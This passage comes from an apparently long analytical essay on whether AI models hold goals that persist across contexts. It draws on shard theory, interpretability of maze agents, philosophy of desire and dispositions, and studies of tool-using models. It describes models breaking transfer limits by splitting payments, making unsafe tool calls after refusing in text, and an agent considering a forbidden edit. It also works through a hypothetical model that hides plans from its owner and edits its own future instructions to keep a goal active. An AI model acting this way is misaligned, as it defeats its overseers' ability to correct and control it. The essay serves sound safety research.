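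Mini and colleagues call these channels a representation of a goal. A reader of the earlier post asked why they weren't just the network's belief about where the cheese was. Turner replied that he counts a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as a change in its cheese-seeking motivation, and that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that aren't motivations. Even if he is right, the edits can't show whether the mouse has a goal or a habit, because a mouse that moved by reflex towards the highest number in a channel would respond the same way as one that wanted the cheese.

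Another of the team's edits raises the same problem. The researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's internal numbers, then subtracted that change as the mouse moved. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese, but a change measured in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place. The edit seems to have kept the network from detecting cheese at that spot more than it weakened any goal of reaching cheese.

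A devaluation test would be hard to run here. The network had no memory and its weights were fixed, so it could not have learned between mazes that the cheese had become worthless. The evidence that it pursued its targets flexibly is better. It found routes through mazes outside its training set, and when researchers edited its channels to mark a location with no cheese as the target, it could often reach that location.

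### Later work on goals inside networks

Researchers have since made similar edits to language models, a technique called activation steering. Turner and colleagues used it on GPT-2, an early language model, in 2023. Anthropic later released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration of an edited model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. These edits show that researchers can control what influences a model, but a model can keep mentioning a bridge without having any goal related to it.

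A closer successor to the maze study is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. The student trained a smaller network on a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, at a different level for each, and no channels were reserved for particular targets. In a test maze, the agent went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. When the student added the same constant to every number in one layer, the agent went for the green key first in 94 per cent.

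Researchers therefore cannot count a network's goals by counting the parts that respond to different things. The thesis covers one game and one small network, and the student cautions that adding constants pushes the network into states it would not normally enter.

The test maze also had no locks, so the keys were useless. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still nearly always went for the blue key. In a contingency degradation test, such persistence would suggest a habit. The maze was an imperfect version of that test, because the agent had probably never encountered keys without locks and had no chance to learn that they were useless. When an edit gave the agent a different target, it could still find its way there. The same network combined a rigid order of targets with flexible navigation, so an agent may choose its aim by habit and still pursue it flexibly.

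### Is there a goal behind the behaviour?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further than shard theory in doubting that AI systems have goals in the ordinary sense. They argue against what they call goal realism, the idea that a system's behaviour comes from a distinct internal goal. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that become active in particular contexts, and that people may then describe the resulting pattern of behaviour as pursuing a goal.

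Belrose and Pope were responding to an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. According to the argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because many goals would lead a model to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well for other reasons. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same kind of counting, we would wrongly expect networks to fail on new data, since far more functions fit only the training examples than fit new examples as well. They add that even a restricted version of this reasoning works only if goals are more fundamental than behaviour, as they would be if a network had a separate slot for its goal.

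They doubt that training would produce such a slot. A network that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information that was useless for its current goal, while a more specialised network would need to keep less. Even an explicit internal objective might not determine what the system does. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that a more powerful search would produce plans that exploit quirks of the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning plots to prevent lawsuits.

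They also argue that goals lack the precise content that realists attribute to them. A frog snaps at small dark specks in the air, which are usually flies. Its evolution did not determine whether it aims at flies or at specks, because catching one usually meant catching the other. The server model's aim may be similarly indeterminate if every training task with a running service also had a passing status check. Researchers could still test how the model behaves on a server where the check passes but customers can't book.

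Critics answered that training a whole network at once does not stop it from developing separate parts, since evolution also acted on whole organisms and produced highly modular ones. They added that a reductionist could identify a goal with some mechanism inside the system instead of with its behaviour. They also objected that explicit goals explain much of what people do. For example, someone books a flight because she wants to be in New York and knows the flight will take her there.

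The dispute about counting continued in the comments on the essay. Steven Byrnes argued that a powerful AI with almost any goal would give the right answers in training because doing so would serve that goal, so its success would reveal little about what the goal was. Another commenter cited the agent that learned to go to the coin's old location. Researchers fixed it by moving the coin around in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those levels. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) argues that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the more the counting differs from how developers actually train systems.

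The tests described in the previous section work whichever side is right. Belrose and Pope accept that a goal cannot change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation, so a reductionist can still use outcome devaluation. If a collection of heuristics passed that test and found new ways round obstacles, it would be no easier to stop even if its goal were only a description of its behaviour. Shard theory itself allows for some internal goals, in the form of many smaller computations that each represent an outcome and steer towards it, though it has no central goal slot.

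### Is the theory too loose?

In shard theory, shards come from past rewards, so someone who knows how a system was trained can predict them in advance, as Turner's team did with the straight-line distance to the cheese. Without such predictions, the theory could seem to fit any observation. If the server model restarted the service, one could say that a shard was active, and if it didn't, that the shard was inactive or another one outweighed it.

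The same project also shows that the theory is compatible with many different results. The team had expected to find a goal of reaching the cheese and a goal of reaching the corner, and at first dismissed mazes where the mouse's behavior fitted neither as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the network's goals were richer than those two. They had also expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when the fork was farther from the corner. In their main analysis it chose the cheese more often, and they said they did not fully understand why. Prediction is harder still for language models, because their training covers so much text and so many tasks that almost any new situation resembles something in it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure which resemblances matter.

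It is also unclear when two activations belong to the same shard. Suppose the server model revives a website on Monday and a database on Tuesday. Pope and Turner group computations by the similarity of the rewards that built them, but they don't specify how similar the rewards must be. Grouping by location in the network would fail wherever the same channels serve several targets, as they did in the key-collecting game. Grouping behaviours by the outcome they depend on may be more useful for telling goals from habits. If the model learns that the company has closed and then abandons both the website and the database, a single aim probably guided both revivals. If the revivals came from two separate shards, retraining that removed one could leave the other untouched.

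*Shard theory is it true for humans* raises a different objection, from psychology. Shard theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to particular cues, but the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make values less dependent on the situations in which people learned them. For example, someone who has enjoyed pork for forty years may give it up within a week of reading how farmers keep pigs, before any reward has strengthened the new behaviour. A defender of shard theory could reply that the reading changed the person's world model, so that pork now activates a long-standing concern about cruelty. If so, a single new belief can extend a value to situations where acting on it has never been rewarded. A language model takes in new information during every task, so its values could spread in the same way.

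### Reflection and the merging of shards

A capable system's shards might merge into a more unified set of priorities. Suppose one shard favours keeping servers running and another favours saving money, so the model keeps starting machines and shutting them down. A fixed policy about which machines to run would serve both aims better. A system that can model its own behaviour may notice this and adopt such a policy. If it resolves many conflicts this way, it could end up applying the same priorities in every context.

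The result might be a compromise that gives weight to all the shards, but it might also favour the shards that plan. Suppose one of the model's shards is a simple rule to stop when the owner objects. The rule has no effect until the owner objects, so it cannot block a plan to keep the owner from finding out. Simple restraints like this could lose their influence while the aims they restrained survive.

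People also revise their own tendencies. Pope told AXRP that people endorse some parts of how they plan more than others, partly because of feedback from other people. Someone might happily take a pill that made them better at programming in JavaScript than in Python, but they would want to remain a good person.

A trigger-bound goal could also spread without a conflict. If the goal is to keep the service running indefinitely, then while that goal is active, the model has a reason to make sure it also pursues the goal later. It might leave itself a note that brings the server task back to its attention, or edit the instructions it will receive in other work. Either action would widen the range of situations that activate the goal.

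None of this is inevitable. Reflection also happens in a context, so a model that thinks about its priorities during a server task may reach different conclusions than it would in conversation. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed during use, so its conclusions last only if it can store them or if developers later train on what it wrote. Many people reflect for a lifetime and still act on different values at work and at home. A goal active only on servers and a rival active only in conversation may also never conflict, leaving the model nothing to resolve. They are more likely to conflict in an agent that has a lasting memory and talks to the owner while it works on the server.

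## The view that a real goal holds across situations

Shard theory treats a value as real even if it influences behaviour only in some situations. A critic can reply that an aim with such a narrow range is not a goal. If a model works hard to keep a service running while it has server commands, but ignores the service once it loses them, perhaps it never wanted the service to run. The most widely held philosophical account of desire offers serious support for this criticism.

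### Wanting as a disposition to act

The simplest form of the account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself in suitable conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when something hits it. This definition is too broad, since a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Michael Smith defends a version that includes beliefs, in which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to produce it. Robert Stalnaker's similar definition, which *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes, refers instead to the actions that would tend to produce the outcome if the person's beliefs were true. A man who switches on a broken kettle can therefore want tea, because the kettle would boil if his belief that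 it works were true.

The argument that a real goal holds across situations rests on the words "whatever actions". In the encyclopedia's example, Janet desires a yellow mango, so she is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Her actions change with her beliefs, but the same desire explains why they all lead towards a mango. If she instead opened the fridge whenever she was in the kitchen and never did anything else about mangoes, even when a friend offered to buy her one, her behaviour would look more like a habit involving the fridge than a desire for a mango.

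The same reasoning applies to the server. If the model has lost its login but still wants the service up, it should be disposed to get the service running through an engineer who it knows will follow its advice. If the model doesn't slant its advice toward that goal, it lacks the disposition that Smith's account identifies with wanting. Smith also holds that a desire tends to endure when a person perceives that its object is missing, but here the supposed desire has gone even though the model knows the service is down.

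Lasting desires also explain reactions that nobody planned. Nora, for example, is delighted to notice a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen, even though she wasn't looking for any. A natural explanation is that she has a standing desire to try new kinds of tea. A goal that lapsed between tasks could not explain her delight.

### How much generality the account needs

A disposition can be perfectly general without being a desire. Graham Oddie, whose objection to Stalnaker the same post discusses, imagines Radioman, who has a chip in his brain, planted by a demon, that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He would do this in kitchens, cars and shops, and would adapt to whatever he believed about the switches, but he still doesn't seem to want the radios on.

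A desire also doesn't have to show itself in every situation where the person could get what she says she wants. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants to drink some milk, but the milk in the fridge is spoiled. She believes it is the only milk available, and her path to the fridge is clear, but she has no inclination to drink it. They argue that she does want to drink milk, but only certain ways of drinking it would satisfy her desire.

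One could object that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but that other desires, such as the desire not to get sick, stop her. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer with the example of Trina, who wants a tree planted to hide her neighbour's plastic statue. The only trees she can get today are bonsais. She wouldn't mind having one, so no competing desire stops her, but she still has no inclination to get one.

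So when an agent passes up a chance to bring something about, we may be learning exactly what it wants. This only partly supports the view that the server model has a real goal. Millie is put off by a feature of the milk and Trina by a feature of the tree, but the booking service would be the same whether the model restarted it or the engineer did so on the model's advice. Either the model wants to do the restarting itself, or its desire depends on its setting and not on the result.

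A fair test of the goal in conversation must not recreate the server task by asking whether the model would protect the service if someone gave it a login. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if we make the conditions that trigger a disposition too broad, anyone with a desire will count as having the disposition, because they would bring about what they desire if they could. The login test proves even less, since a model with only a routine would also restart the service.

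A variant of the account, which the encyclopedia attributes to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, more easily allows for local goals. It holds that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions, even if the state doesn't currently dispose the agent to act. In a trained network, a state's function would plausibly depend on what it did to earn reward. A state that earned reward by keeping servers running could have that function even if it had never played a role in conversation.

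Some philosophers go further and count only occurrent desires as real, meaning those currently playing a role in someone's mind. Ben has wanted new skates for two months but rarely thinks about them. On this view, for most of that time he has only a disposition to generate the desire. A model whose desire arises when it gets a login would be in much the same position. The remaining difference is that many things could revive Ben's desire, such as a shop window, a cold morning or a friend's remark, but only getting a login revives the model's.

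### The intentional stance

Another, more practical argument for generality is that people attribute goals largely to predict what someone will do in situations they have not yet observed. If engineers had to watch the model in every setting to find out whether its goal applied there, attributing the goal would not help them predict its behaviour. *Dimensions of Desire* (2008) raises this problem for definitions that measure desires by their effect on behaviour. Under such definitions, we could not tell what someone desired until they acted, and if small changes in the situation changed their decision, there would seem to have been no stable desire beforehand.

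Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) bases a theory of mind on predictive success. An observer can predict what a system will do by taking the physical stance, which means working from its material and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was built to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this last method predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs and desires.

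Dennett gives no figure for how much prediction is enough. His earlier article *Intentional Systems* (1971) required only that the method work "at least sometimes". His lectern example shows that attributing a desire must also yield predictions that we could not easily have made without it. The lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but Dennett disqualifies it because we already knew that it would stay put and tailored the desire to fit.

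The thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs about heat, because its few states could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving it eyes to notice shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. As he adds to it, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

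Dennett makes all these additions to a device that does one job. They bring it closer to being a real believer because it can learn about the temperature in more ways and do more about it. He does not ask whether it would still value warmth outside that job. Another of his examples is a chess computer that won't take a knight if it would lose a rook as a result. We predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, although it has no goals outside the game. His criterion requires a wide range of successful predictions, but they can all come from one setting.

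For the booking service, the intentional stance is worth using if it helps engineers predict what the model will do when they block its usual commands in ways nobody anticipated. If a list of the model's trained steps predicts its behaviour just as well, the design stance is enough. The best interpretation also has to account for both the model's server work and the advice it gives in conversation. If that advice shows no slant, the best interpretation will include a goal that applies only when the model has server access.

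### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively in any setting, which goes further than doubting local goals. One definition it criticises is from MacDermott and colleagues, who call a decision goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises for that outcome. By this definition, a mouse that always steps towards the cheese is much more goal-directed than one that wanders at random.

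The paper considers a case where there is no cheese for the mouse to find. No path is then better than another for getting cheese, so the mouse's movements can't show whether it is trying to get any. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. The mouse therefore scores zero, but the paper points out that zero is the highest score any behaviour could get in this case. The booking model often can't affect the outcome in conversation either, so a score of zero there would not be evidence about what it wants.

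The paper's conceptual objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, for its own sake or to relieve hunger, and it may or may not go for cheese in another grid. Observers generally struggle to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition, such as "keep the service up" and "keep the service up while I have server access." These two goals predict different behavior, though, and we can distinguish them using the case of the engineer who promises to follow the model's advice. Some pairs of goals will always fit all the available evidence, but the same is true of theories in any science.

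The paper also reports a search for goals inside networks. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

This result does not fully support the conclusion, because sorting points into two classes is a skill and the networks had no outcome to steer towards. Weights are also a poor place to look, since two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned. In the maze study, Turner's team had more success using activations, the numbers a network produces as it runs.

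The paper's larger argument, which draws on Dennett, is that if attributing a goal is a way of predicting behaviour, and two different attributions can both predict well, then a measurement shows only how well a system fits the framework someone chose for it. Dennett had already tried to discourage this reading. He wrote that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is a perfectly objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett accepted that two rival interpretations might work about equally well, but held that whether they do is also a matter of fact.

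Goal-directedness can be measured relative to a proposed outcome, a set of situations and a rival explanation, just as speed can be measured relative to a frame of reference. The paper is right that researchers often leave these unstated, and it accepts that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. It recommends realistic simulations in which researchers watch for features such as persistence. They would have to name an outcome there too, because an agent persists in pursuing something.

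### People who are ruthless only at work

The main case against requiring a goal to appear everywhere comes from human character. The philosopher John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that few people have broad traits such as honesty or courage. In his view, many people instead have local traits, which are dispositions reliable in one narrow type of situation. A person might be courageous when sailing in rough weather with friends but not when facing a hostile crowd.

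Doris drew on a 1920s study by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. One kind of dishonesty only weakly predicted another, with an average correlation of about 0.2. But children who copied from an answer key on one test were very likely to copy from a key on a similar test months later, with a correlation close to 0.8.

He also used an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973), in which 40 seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. The experiment shows that a small pressure can change how many people help, but it is weaker evidence about how consistently any one person would behave, because each student faced only one degree of hurry.

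The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for consistency in how each person's behaviour varies across situations. With Jack Wright, they had observers follow 84 children at a summer camp for an average of more than 150 hours each and record how they reacted in five situations, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, but one mainly towards peers who teased them and the other mainly towards adults who warned them. The researchers split each child's record into two parts and compared the patterns. The correlation averaged a little under 0.5 for verbal aggression and was lower for some other behaviour, such as friendly talk. Mischel and Shoda (1995) called these patterns if-then profiles, because they describe a child who does X if the situation is A and Y if it is B.

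This evidence is about behavior, and doesn't directly show whether goals also vary by situation. A manager might be ruthless at work and gentle everywhere else. She may have a standing goal, such as becoming rich, that ruthlessness serves only at work. Mischel and Shoda's explanation allows for this, since they thought that if-then profiles come from a stable network of expectations, feelings and goals, different parts of which become active in different situations. Alternatively, she may care about beating her rivals only while she is working. At dinner, a friend from a competing firm might ask her a question that she could answer misleadingly to win a contract. If she isn't tempted at all, and isn't holding back for the sake of the friendship, she probably doesn't care about beating her rivals that evening.

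On Monday she is undercutting competitors again, with a tactic nobody at the firm has seen before. If her colleagues assume that she wants to win, they can predict much of what she will do, including how she will respond to obstacles that are new to her. They can learn from the dinner when to stop making that assumption, but they would be foolish to conclude from it that she has no real aim at work.

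Holistic theories of desire, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fit such people best. They treat desiring something as having enough of a set of typical features, such as acting to bring it about, taking pleasure in it and attending to reasons for it. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* similarly treats belief as an open-ended cluster of dispositions and compares it to a personality trait such as being smart. A person can therefore lack a few of the features of a desire and still have it. The number needed is vague, but the manager surely has enough while she is at work.

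### The redescription problem

Defenders of generality can accept all this and still argue that the manager fits their view. They might say that she has the same preference in every context, to win whenever she is at work, and that it doesn't apply at the dinner. Some ordinary desires are conditional, such as wanting to have a beer later if one isn't too tired. But if "pursue G only in context C" always amounts to a general preference of this kind, then every goal is general and the requirement excludes nothing.

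The server example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the model tries to keep the service up when it has access to the server, but has no preference either way in conversation. There are four possible states, depending on whether the model has access and whether the service is up. A single preference gives each state one value, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

| Preference | Access, service up | Access, service down | No access, service up | No access, service down |
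|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be the one keeping it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never to have a failed service in its care | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| That the service runs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model with the first preference would ask for access during a conversation. With the second, it would give up its login if the service looked hard to repair, because without access it has nothing in its care. More generally, if both states without access have the value *x*, the model should give up its login whenever the chance of repair falls below *x*. Each of these rewritings therefore gives the model some attitude towards its own access, which engineers could test. The third preference is the standing goal, which would slant the model's advice.

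A trigger-bound goal may fit none of the rows. While the model is on the server, it may care whether the service runs next year, long after it has lost its login, but not care about this in conversation. The same future state would then need two values, and each row can give it only one. Describing this model requires one row for choices it makes with access, another for choices it makes without, and a rule to follow the row for its current setting.

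That instruction applies everywhere, so the goal is general again. But we could do the same for any behaviour by writing a separate row for every situation, with a 1 for whatever the model does there and a 0 for everything else. Generality in this sense excludes nothing, because even a fixed routine or Dennett's lectern would count as having a general preference.

One way to give it content again is to require simplicity. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers pictures made of 900 black and white dots, most of them forming regular bars and some altered at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer bits if there are few enough exceptions. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one ever finds that description.

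In an invented example, engineers log 300 decisions by the server model, 200 made on the server and 100 in conversations where its advice could affect the service. Each decision is a choice among four options, which takes 2 bits to record, so the full list takes 600 bits. Stating "it picks whatever keeps the service up" takes 60 bits, and correcting each error takes 11. If this description is wrong about 10 server decisions and 75 conversations, the total is 60 + 85 × 11 = 995 bits, which is longer than the list. Adding "when it has access" takes 20 more bits and limits the description to the server decisions. With the conversation decisions listed individually, the total is 80 + 10 × 11 + 100 × 2 = 390 bits. The goal is therefore a real pattern in this record only when it is restricted to situations where the model has access.

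A goal with many special conditions would lose this advantage, since each condition adds to the length. But length depends on the language of the description, so a language with no short expression for "server access" would make the local goal look more complicated. A short list of trained steps might also describe the record more briefly than a goal would, if the engineers had used only familiar obstacles.

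Requiring new predictions is therefore stricter. Before the test, someone has to state the goal and its condition, and predict what the model will do when the engineers block its route in an unfamiliar way. Anyone who rewrites the preference after each result is doing what we did with the lectern.

The third possibility is to look for a shared internal cause. If the same computation produced the restart command, the scheduled job and the search for a password, and weakening it reduced all three, the goal would be more than a convenient summary of the behaviour. This would be strong evidence, but it is too much to require. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* notes that several different algorithms within one system may direct it towards the same goal. Dennett likewise separates the pattern in people's behaviour from any matching pattern in their brains. He thought it likely that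 the brain contains some version of the pattern, but held that the pattern in behaviour does not depend on this.

### How narrow a context can be

The generality requirement is right that a goal must guide different actions within a context as the agent's beliefs and the obstacles change. Smith's "whatever actions", the improved thermostat and the manager's new tactic all require this variety. A goal can be real without being present in every context, though its absence from some contexts limits where we can use it to predict behaviour.

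The critic's point about tools still holds when the context is narrow enough. If the model stops trying as soon as it loses the restart command, even though it could still schedule a job or start a copy elsewhere, its disposition does seem tied to that command. If it works around the loss of any single command and stops only when it loses all access, the commands are interchangeable means to something it is after. Removing one tool at a time, while leaving others that would work, is therefore more informative than removing them all at once.

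## Why a goal might show only when an AI has tools

Suppose engineers take away all of a model's server tools, and it stops trying to keep a booking service running. This has three possible explanations. The disposition to keep the service running may be inactive in conversation because nothing there triggers it. It may be present, but the model has no way to affect the server. Or it may be present and held back, so that the model doesn't act on it even when it could do so by slanting its advice. Training may have produced that restraint, for instance by rewarding accommodating answers in conversation, or the model may be waiting because it expects people to notice slanted advice.

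A routine, or a goal that needs a trigger, would be inactive in conversation. A standing goal would fail to show there only if it had no opportunity to act or something held it back. The difference matters because a goal that is only held back could start to influence conversations as soon as the restraint weakened.

### Masked dispositions

Philosophers have studied cases where something stops a disposition from showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass would not break if struck, but many philosophers hold that it is still disposed to break and that the packing masks this disposition. The packing interrupts the process that would lead from the blow to the break, without changing the glass.

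A disposition can also disappear just when it would have shown. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* describes David Lewis's example of a sorcerer who will make a fragile glass sturdy the instant anything strikes it. A model whose goal is inactive in conversation resembles this glass, since the goal is gone just when someone asks for advice it could slant, while a model that holds its goal back resembles a fragile glass protected by packing. Neither glass breaks and neither model gives slanted advice, so observers need another way to tell the two models apart.

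Lack of opportunity is another, separate explanation. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that a key loses its power to open his front door if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Similarly, revoking a model's login removes its power to restart a server without changing its weights.

The comparison with packing is imperfect because packing is separate from the glass, while a trained restraint is part of the same network as the disposition it restrains. On a common view, an object whose own properties stop it from breaking isn't fragile. Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts masks should accept internal ones too. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it whole without harm, but peeling it would expose the poison already inside. In *Conflicts of desire*, she argues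 that a person torn between two desires can have two conflicting dispositions to act. A model could likewise be disposed both to keep the service up and to accommodate the owner, but usually act on the second disposition in conversation.

Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, say instead that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, a model under restraint is not disposed to protect the service in conversation. Engineers don't have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree on what would happen if someone removed the packing.

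### How to tell the explanations apart

An experimenter could change the conversation by bringing in the engineer from the earlier example, who will follow the model's advice. The experimenter could also weaken any restraint on that advice.

| Explanation | The model can affect the service through advice | The experimenter also weakens the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Advice stays neutral | Advice stays neutral |
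| No opportunity | Advice favours keeping the service up | Advice still favours keeping it up |
| Held back | Advice stays neutral | Advice begins to favour keeping it up |

Experimenters can weaken a restraint with instructions that permit slanted advice, with further training or by editing the network's activations. Any of these could also create a disposition the model didn't have before. The experimenter should therefore make the same change to a copy of the model from before its server training. If that copy also begins to favour the service, the result is not evidence of what the server training produced.

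If the model chooses to hold back, its restraint should depend on what it expects to happen, and should ease when it believes nobody will check its advice. If training built in the restraint, it should depend more on how closely the conversation resembles those in which training rewarded it.

### The same requests with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on identical requests with and without tools. The researchers simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments to get round the limit. According to the paper's summary, both models always followed the rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85 per cent of cases when they had a tool for making transfers.

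In one case, a model was asked to transfer $2,000 as an internal correction. It replied that this exceeded the limit when it had no tools, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had them.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the main measure counted attempted and completed transfers, and a model without the tool could make neither. It is fairer to compare those transfers with text advice that broke the rules. Only Llama never gave such advice. Mistral gave it in 2 per cent of text-only cases when the prompt claimed administrative authority, and in 18 per cent when it required arithmetic or described an emergency. Even Llama's record may reflect a lack of opportunity, since a model that cannot move money gives up nothing by refusing. The researchers could have tested this by asking for written payment instructions that a clerk would carry out.

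A violation also doesn't show that the model had a goal. Something can behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it breaks when struck because a man who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears something strike it. Similarly, a model that misunderstands a limit can look determined to complete the transfer in spite of it.

The pattern of violations fits misunderstanding better than a determination to get the user's outcome despite the rules. A determined model should have tried hardest in emergencies, but Llama broke the rules in only 12 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent of plain requests. The rate was highest, at 85 per cent, when the prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, which made it less clear that the limit applied. It was 82 per cent when the model had to do arithmetic first. The emergency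 rate may instead have been low because those prompts resembled manipulation that safety training had taught the model to refuse.

Splitting the payment is better evidence of a goal, because the model changed its method to reach the same outcome. But the user had asked for that outcome, so it suggests at most a goal of completing the assigned task. The model could also have learned the trick from its training text, since splitting a sum that exceeds a limit is a familiar one.

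The exact rates are also uncertain. In one version of the simulation, the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it let them through. On the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted violations in 82 per cent of cases in the blocking version but completed them in 41 per cent in the permissive version. The researchers attribute the gap to enforcement, but the permissive version enforced nothing, so some other difference must have affected the results.

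### Does a trained restraint weaken when tools appear?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversation. A model may therefore have a disposition to do what users ask that learned refusals mask in some conversations. If those refusals are weaker when the model has tools, it could do things in agentic work that it would refuse to do in conversation.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: as plain conversation, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply. They then used fixed rules to check whether the model's tool calls were unsafe, for example because they requested protected data or filled in a false approval.

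The researchers measured how many of the requests that a model had refused in conversation led to an unsafe call in the ordinary version with tools. The share ranged from 10 per cent for Command R 7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Qwen had refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in conversation, and it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools. Adding pressure changed the shares much less than giving the models tools had.

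To look for the restraint inside the networks, the researchers averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gave them a "refusal direction", a pattern whose strength they could measure in any response. The pattern was weaker with tools than without them in four of the five models. It also helped to predict whether a model would make an unsafe call. In a random pair of responses, one with an unsafe call and one without, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe one 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

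Restoring the weakened signal to its conversational level stopped only 13 to 34 per cent of the unsafe calls in four models, so the weaker signal does not fully explain them. In Gemma 3 27B it stopped 90 per cent, but that model had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Most of the reduction came from models making no call at all. When they did make a call, it was still unsafe at least 80 per cent of the time, so the signal affected whether a model acted more than how safely it acted.

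The same team also removed the refusal direction while the models were answering in text, which is close to removing whatever might mask a disposition to comply with harmful requests. Command R then refused 33 per cent of harmful requests instead of 68 per cent. Removing a random direction made almost no difference, which suggests that the edit did weaken a restraint. Refusals also fell in Mistral and Llama, though by less, but they rose in Gemma and in Qwen, the model with the largest gap between conversation and tool use. The evidence for a masked disposition is therefore clearest in Command R, the model with the smallest gap.

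As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts with tools also used different wording and named particular tools, so the wording may account for some of the gap. Safety reminders in the developer's instructions reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25 per cent under neutral instructions to 3 per cent for Gemma, and from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen.

A refusal may not even stop a model from carrying out the request in the same response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found cases in all six models they tested where the model refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out with a tool call. In 219 cases, this happened despite instructions that stressed safety. A change of setting cannot explain the contradiction, because the model had the tools and the opportunity throughout the response. Its words and its tool calls seem to have been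 under partly separate control.

Tools may also affect which actions a model considers. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compares runs in which an agent called Sol had the same instructions but either a narrow or a broader set of tools. With the narrow set, Sol deliberated about a forbidden edit in one of seven runs and never made it. With the broader set, it did so in five of seven and made the edit in two. This could mean that the broader tools activated an aim, but an agent with any aim has more reason to think about an action when it becomes easy. The paper also treats the result only as an association, since the broader tools changed both how much effort the edit took and what else the agent could do.

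### One conflict in several settings

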